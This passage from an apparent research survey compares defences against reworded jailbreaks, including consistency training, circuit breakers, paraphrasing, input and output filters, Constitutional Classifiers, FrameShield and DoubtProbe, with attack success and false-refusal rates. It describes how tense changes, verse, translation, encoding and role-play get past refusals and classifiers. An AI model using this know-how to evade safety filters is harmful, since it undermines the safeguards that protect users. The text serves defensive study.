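These games are much further from everyday language than a change of tense, and the prompts also told the model never to refuse, so the results are poor predictors of how refusals would carry over between tenses. They do show that training can make attacks in one form rarely succeed while leaving the model almost unprotected against a near copy of that form.

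### Deep alignment and circuit breakers

Two existing defences are designed to cover more than particular wordings. Deep alignment, from Qi and colleagues, trains a model on replies that begin to give harmful help and then turn into refusals, so that it learns to stop even after it has started to comply. When Klerings and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, the gap in ASR@10 between plain commands and the most successful form was 25 points without this training and 19 points with it.

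A six-point difference on 100 requests could be chance. The weak result is also unsurprising, because deep alignment mainly targets attacks that force the opening words of a reply, and a conditional request doesn't do that.

Circuit breakers, from Zou and colleagues, train a model to scramble its internal activations when they start to represent harmful content, so that it produces incoherent text instead of harmful help. In principle, this should work however the request is worded. Klerings and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral 7B, both trained this way. Harmful commands reliably triggered the scrambling, but requests in the other forms mostly got ordinary refusals.

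The paper concludes that circuit breakers can't fix the weakness to grammar. Its evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because an ordinary refusal still blocks the request and the paper gives no success rates for these models. It does show that the mechanism responds differently to different forms of a request. The models also refused more of the harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors.

### Teaching a model to treat two prompts alike

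Consistency training uses pairs of prompts that a model should treat the same way, such as a plain harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak. If the model already refuses the plain request, its behaviour there can serve as the example for the jailbreak version, so developers don't have to write new refusals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the method.

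In the output-based version, called bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers the plain prompt. Fine-tuning then makes it more likely to give the same answer to the altered prompt. The activation-based version ignores the answer and compares the model's internal activations while it reads the two prompts:

loss = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h is an activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the matching activation in the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers all layers and the final tokens that the two prompts share. A loss of zero would mean that the model processes those tokens as if the jailbreak weren't there.

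Irpan and colleagues trained each model on 830 to 1,330 pairs of requests in which it had refused the plain version but answered the altered one. The jailbreaks used role-play, added text before or after the request, or hid it in a long list of harmless ones, so none was a form-based attack.

The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as percentages. ClearHarm and WildGuardTest contain harmful requests in jailbreaks, while XSTest and this part of WildJailbreak contain harmless prompts that look harmful.

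| Training | ClearHarm, ASR | WildGuardTest, ASR | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Output-based | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation-based | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

Output-based training stopped far more jailbreaks than activation-based training, but refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from about 2% to 27%. Activation-based training kept those refusals low, but more than half of the ClearHarm attacks still worked. The trade-off was milder on Gemma 3 27B, where output-based training cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered fell only from 97.1% to 89.4%.

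Irpan and colleagues did not include harmless lookalikes in the training data, but they expect that including them, a standard way to limit over-refusal, would help. They also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals written by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The resulting model answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 73.1% when trained on its own answers, but the attack success rate on ClearHarm was also higher, at 11.2%. The benefit of training a model on its own answers is therefore less clear for jailbreaks than the idea suggests.

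### Training on the model's current answers

Output-based training teaches the model to copy a fixed set of answers, so it may memorise their wording. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) proposed a version that scores new answers throughout training. These answers are "on-policy", which means they come from the model in its current state.

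The method uses two copies of the same model. The student sees the altered prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, which never changes, sees the plain prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. For each token, the training signal is

δ = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

Suppose the student begins with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 60% and the teacher gave 1%. Then δ is the natural log of 0.60 / 0.01, or about 4.1, and training makes the word much less likely. If the student instead begins with "Sorry", which it gave 30% and the teacher gave 90%, δ is about −1.1, and training makes the word more likely.

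Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests in role-play jailbreaks. For the hardest test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. Each attacker then had eight sessions of up to five attempts for each of 83 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once.

| Model | No defence | Output-based | On-policy |
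|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Jailbreaks from a fixed set succeeded less than 5% of the time on every model with either method, so on-policy training showed an advantage only when the attacker could adapt. The detailed results in the paper's table average 9.6% for output-based training, though the text gives several other averages.

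The perfect score for output-based training on GPT-OSS-20B is misleading because the training badly damaged the model, whose score on a mathematics test fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. After on-policy training, the model still scored 88.4%. Han and colleagues also report that the output-based version refused many more harmless requests, but they give no over-refusal rates for the jailbreak experiments.

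On-policy training also lowered Qwen3 8B's scores, from 80.8% to 59.2% in mathematics and from 57.1% to 37.9% on difficult science questions. The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title fits GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics score much better than it fits these results.

### Could consistency training work for changes of form?

The output-based and on-policy methods need only a pair of prompts and a good response to one of them. A developer could pair a command with a conditional version, a verse version or a Hindi translation. The activation-based method is harder to apply because it compares activations at the tokens that both prompts share at the end. A request and its translation may share only the few markers that the chat format adds after the user's message. Matching activations at those markers might still be enough, since Zhao and colleagues found that the decision to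 refuse seems to form there, but this would need testing.

Rephrasing a request can also change what it asks for, a problem that removable jailbreaks don't create. A model should treat two wordings the same only if they ask for the same thing. Pairing "How did people bake bread in the Middle Ages?" with a command for a modern recipe in training would teach the model to ignore a real difference. With harmful requests, the same mistake could make a model refuse legitimate questions about history. People would have to check that the paired requests mean the same thing, and training would need harmless pairs to show the model when to answer fully.

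The method also copies whatever the model does with the plain prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer to a command in English, consistency training can teach it to give the same answer in Hindi. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by removing requests that the model didn't refuse in their plain form. Training a model to match its English refusals also can't teach it a low-resource language that it barely understands.

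## Can filters and rewriting stop rephrased requests?

Developers can also add protection around a model without changing it. Some systems rewrite each request before it reaches the model, and others block harmful requests or replies. When Panda and Rai had a second model rewrite emotional requests in a neutral style, the requests' average success rate on HarmBench fell from 36% to 11%. Filters that check only the request can miss a rewording, just as models can. Such filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of harmful requests in the present tense but only 27% in the past tense. Harm is often easier to detect in the reply, because a disguised request may get a plainly worded answer.

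### Rewriting a request before the model reads it

In a paraphrasing defence, a second model rewords each request, and the protected model sees only the new wording. This should remove machine-optimised strings, since they have no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. The defence has less to remove from a past-tense question such as "How did people bake bread?", which is ordinary English, and a faithful paraphrase would keep the past tense. Turning the question into a command would change its meaning, and a historian who asked it would get a recipe instead of an account of past practice.

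Back-translation translates a request into another language and back. This can remove slang and misspellings, but it can also introduce odd wording that sometimes makes models less likely to refuse, as with the translationese in Minionese.

Another defence with the same name uses a model to guess which request would have led to the protected model's reply. If the protected model refuses the guessed request, the system withholds the reply. The guess may be plainly worded even if the original request was a poem.

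A system can also translate every request into a language in which the model refuses reliably, usually English. Bin Safi's ITRANS experiment, in which a model first converted requests into ordinary Hindi script, suggests that this can work. But the translator has to understand the original request, which is hardest in the languages where models refuse least reliably.

All these methods can lose meaning. Suppose a home baker writes:

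> My starter woke and doubled overnight;
> what comes before the oven's heat and light?

The baker has a sourdough starter ready to use and wants to know the steps up to baking. The table shows what three kinds of rewriting might do to the couplet.

| Method | Possible result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | My starter doubled in size overnight. What should I do before I bake it? | The starter itself now seems to go into the oven |
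| Back-translation through German | My appetiser woke up and doubled overnight. What comes before the heat and light of the oven? | "Starter" became a first course |
| Neutral request | How do I make sourdough bread? | The starter is no longer ready, so the answer may begin with a week of feeding it |

A system that rewrites a harmful poem could misread a metaphor, making the rewrite look harmless. If the protected model receives only the rewrite, it answers a harmless question and the attacker gains nothing. But if the system checks the rewrite and then passes on the original poem, the harmful request reaches the model.

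### How well does style neutralisation work?

Panda and Rai tested their defence on the requests that GPT-4.1 had reworded in eleven tones. GPT-4.1 rewrote them again in a neutral style before the 16 target models received them. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Collection | Plain request | Emotional rewrite | After neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9 | 28.8 | 7.6 |
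| JailbreakHub | 32.1 | 48.7 | 5.7 |
| HarmBench | 10.4 | 36.1 | 11.0 |

On Llama 3.3 70B, the HarmBench rate fell from 63% to 14%, close to the 10.5% for plain requests.

Panda and Rai regard these drops as causal evidence that style itself makes the attacks work. The MultiJail and HarmBench results fit this explanation, since removing the tone brought success rates nearly back to those of the plain requests. But on JailbreakHub the rate fell far below that of the plain requests, so the rewriting must have removed more than the added tone. GPT-4.1 may have cut jailbreak instructions already in the prompts, or made the requests milder. Neutralising the plain requests as well would show how much of the effect comes from changes in content.

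Some of the drop may also be due to fewer tries, if each request had eleven emotional versions but only one neutralised version.

Neutralisation adds a call to a large model for every message. It could also remove relevant information. If someone asking about a medical symptom is frightened, their fear may be a reason to answer differently.

### Filters that read the request

An input filter is usually a classifier that labels a request safe or unsafe before the model's answer reaches the user. Developers train it on examples, so it can have the same gaps as refusal training.

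Andriushchenko and Flammarion came across such a filter when they tested o1-mini and o1-preview through OpenAI's programming interface. It let through 22% of present-tense requests and 73% of past-tense ones. The study doesn't show whether the filter responded to the tense or to the change from a command to a question.

Filters, like a model's refusals, are even less reliable against repeated attempts. But a filter that blocks one version of a request is likely to block similar versions too.

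Input filters can also miss harm in other languages and scripts, as the models in *BanglaShield* often did when they rated Bangla prompts for safety.

### Filters that read the reply

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that rejecting harmful replies seems easier than preparing for every possible wording of a request. Someone can ask for a bread recipe with a command, a couplet or a question in Hindi, but the reply will usually mention flour and an oven. An output filter can therefore recognise the recipe even when the request takes a new form.

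Input and output filters can also make up for each other's failures. If an input filter blocks a share *i* of harmful requests, the model answers a share *c* of the rest, and an output filter blocks a share *o* of the harmful answers, then

success rate = (1 − i) × c × (1 − o)

The o1 filter caught 27% of past-tense requests. If the model gave harmful answers to half of the rest (an invented value for *c*), the attack would succeed 36.5% of the time without an output filter. An output filter that caught 90% of the harmful answers would reduce this to about 3.7%.

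An output filter loses its advantage when the reply is also in an unusual form. The Base64 attack in *Jailbroken* included an instruction to encode the reply, which a filter would have to decode.

Classical Chinese causes a similar problem. In one test, 36% of harmful prompts in Classical Chinese succeeded on DeepSeek-Reasoner even though Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, checked the replies. Translating the replies into modern Chinese and then English before the check lowered the rate to 26%. The test probably used 50 requests, so the difference is about five successes and could be due to chance. The prompts also combined Classical Chinese with other techniques.

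Some replies make sense only alongside the request. "Mix 500 grams of the first with 350 of the second" could describe bread dough or something dangerous. A filter that reads the whole exchange can tell which, if it can interpret the request.

### How defences perform across languages

Atil and colleagues tested two defences in ten languages in November 2025. One was a small output classifier. They used multilingual language models to turn each reply into a list of numbers, then trained one or two further layers to label the reply. All the training replies were Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to plain HarmBench requests.

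The table shows the version that did best on each group of replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe replies the classifier flagged. Incoherent replies counted as unsafe.

| Replies tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, plain requests | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Five other models, plain requests | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| All six models, requests written as logical formulas | 0.78 | 0.99 |
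| All six models, requests with reply rules and a machine-optimised string | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Atil and colleagues conclude that the classifier generalises well to jailbreaks but not to other models' replies to plain requests. Its low precision on those replies, 0.55, may simply reflect that fewer of them are unsafe. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If half of all replies are unsafe, 90% of its flags are correct. If only 12% are unsafe, as might happen with plain requests, 55% are correct, even though the classifier is no worse at recognising harm.

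The results are also somewhat optimistic, because Atil and colleagues compared 18 versions and the table shows only the best for each group. Performance varied by language, and the best and worst languages differed between versions. The user's request was the only extra information that significantly improved results with all three underlying language models, which supports reading the whole exchange.

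The other defence, self-verification, was an instruction to the model to check its own reply for harm. The next table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to plain HarmBench requests with and without it, calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 → 0.0 | 8.0 → 0.0 | 5.5 → 0.5 | 4.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.0 | 6.0 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.5 |
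| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.0 → 8.0 | 15.5 → 4.0 | 39.5 → 31.0 | 35.5 → 21.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5 → 27.5 | 44.5 → 36.0 | 17.0 → 3.0 | 47.5 → 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 → 6.5 | 38.0 → 29.5 | 33.0 → 17.0 | 49.5 → 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 → 11.5 | 54.0 → 59.5 | 45.0 → 30.0 | 50.0 → 34.0 |

Self-verification nearly eliminated unsafe replies from the two commercial models, which had given few to begin with. It helped the open-weight models less and made three of them less safe in English. Atil and colleagues suggest that weaker models are worse at following the self-verification instruction. Across all the tests, languages with more unsafe replies before the defence generally still had more afterwards.

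The results with jailbreaks were just as uneven. On requests that included rules for the reply and a machine-optimised string, self-verification cut GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies in Bengali from 82% to 25% but raised Llama 3.1 70B's rate in English from 47.5% to 84.5%.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trains on examples generated by language models. The models work from a constitution, a written description of which content is harmful and which is allowed. When a new threat appears, developers can update the constitution and generate new examples. To limit false refusals, they also train the filters on large collections of harmless requests and replies.

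The original system has two classifiers. The output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it, which stops many common jailbreaks however the request is worded. The input classifier checks the request and can block attempts to get around the output classifier. This addresses disguised replies, because a request for an encoded answer is itself a warning sign.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses classifiers that read the request and reply together, and it works in two stages. A cheap classifier screens every exchange, and a more expensive one examines those that look suspicious. If the first costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share *f*, then

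average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

As a hypothetical example, if a small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and passes 5% of exchanges to a larger one that uses 50, the average is 3.5 units per exchange, compared with 50 if the larger classifier ran every time.

The low-compute stage can be a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the protected model has already produced. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attacks almost as well as separate classifiers. Probes and separate classifiers tended to miss different attacks, so combining them made the system more robust, and it also reduced the compute needed.

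For this comparison, Anthropic set every system to refuse 0.1% of exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-refusal rate on this set was at most 0.1%.

### Separating the goal of a request from its framing

Some detectors look for signs of disguise in the protected model's activations. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a request's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the user presents it). They trained a small network on pairs of prompts that shared either a goal or a framing. For each prompt, the network produces one list of numbers for the goal and another for the framing. Training makes the goal lists similar for prompts that share a goal, and likewise for framing.

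Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It first learns how about 1,200 harmless prompts usually vary. For a new prompt, it subtracts the harmless average from the framing list and rescales the result to get *z*. The score is

s = ‖z − z₀‖²

where z₀ is the part of *z* that lies along the main directions in which harmless prompts differ. A high score means that the framing is unusual in some other way. The threshold is the 95th percentile for harmless framings, so the detector should flag about one in 20 harmless prompts of the same kind.

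FrameShield classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly across eight open models, with the layer chosen separately for each model. JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector, classified 59% to 75% correctly.

The separation was only partial. On Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, and differences in goal explained 18% of it. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allowed some overlap because removing it completely could discard information useful for safety.

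The framings in the experiment included a film script and a conversation with a close friend, which add content to a request, so the results may not apply to changes of tense or language. A detector that uses only the framing could also flag a harmless poem about bread and miss a harmful command in plain English. Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm separately from refusal suggests that a detector could measure harm directly.

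### Comparing a request with its reconstruction

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for disguised requests by taking each request apart and rebuilding it. One model breaks the request into a structured list of its parts. A second step writes a new request from that list alone, and a third compares the new request with the original. If something important has disappeared, the system treats the mismatch as a sign that the original was disguised. A separate check reads the original request for harm, and the system blocks the request if either check finds a problem.

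The table shows how each part affected success rates on Qwen 2.5 72B, as percentages.

| Attack | No defence | Reconstruction only | Harm check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, fluent rewordings by a model | 45.1 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| DAN, role-play prompts | 42.8 | 42.3 | 32.6 | 24.9 |
| CodeAttack, requests hidden in code | 15.2 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.1 |

Reconstruction worked very well on requests hidden in code, but it added nothing to the harm check on fluent rewordings. It probably wouldn't help with past-tense questions or conditionals either, since a model can reconstruct them without losing anything. Reconstructing a harmful poem might strip out its imagery and cause it to be blocked, but a harmless poem might be blocked the same way.

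### False refusals, delay and computing cost

A filter that blocks nearly everything will stop most attacks, so the share of attacks it stops means little without its false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it causes the system to refuse. Yin and colleagues measured false-refusal rates on ordinary instructions and on harmless requests that look suspicious. The table shows some of their results as percentages, with attack success averaged over nine sets of prompts.

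| Defence | Attack success | Refused, ordinary | Refused, suspicious-looking | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.0 | 83.4 | 78.3 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 50 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.4 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 1,307 |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5 |

SmoothLLM has a long delay because it makes several slightly altered copies of each prompt and combines the results. It also refuses many ordinary instructions, as do Llama Guard 2 and 3. A refusal rate of 83% on such instructions would make a chatbot unusable, so the way the team ran these defences may be partly responsible for the high rates.

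DoubtProbe adds only a short delay because it checks the request while the protected model is already writing, and holds back the reply until the check is finished. It still needs substantial computing, since the three reconstruction steps and the harm check each use a large model. The measured delay is a rough estimate, based on ten prompts run three times each. With Llama 3.1 70B in place of Qwen, the average false-refusal rate rose from 1.9% to 4.6%.

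When harmful requests are rare, a filter that blocks even 2% of harmless requests affects many people. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, it would block about 20 harmless requests for each harmful one. At the 0.1% rate used for Constitutional Classifiers++, it would block about one harmless request for each harmful one.

### Which defences have faced attackers who adapt?

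Most of these tests used prompts written without the defence in mind. An attacker who knows about a filter can change the request until it gets through, so a low success rate on fixed prompts may not last.

Yin and colleagues also tested DoubtProbe against three automated attackers that couldn't see inside the defence but could revise their prompts after seeing how the protected system responded. They succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests, compared with an average of 3.3% for the fixed prompts. These were general-purpose attackers, so the results don't show how well the defence handles changes of tense, verse or translation.

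Anthropic had people spend thousands of hours attacking the original Constitutional Classifiers to look for universal jailbreaks, which here means single methods that work on many harmful requests. This is a demanding test, but a filter could pass it and still miss an individual request that is worded unusually.

The past-tense requests that got through the o1 filter weren't designed to evade it, so the 27% block rate may overstate how many requests it would block if someone tried to evade it. Panda and Rai acknowledge that they didn't test style neutralisation against attackers who adapt. Atil and colleagues used existing jailbreaks without adapting them to either defence, and Farzam and colleagues compared FrameShield with other detectors on fixed prompts.
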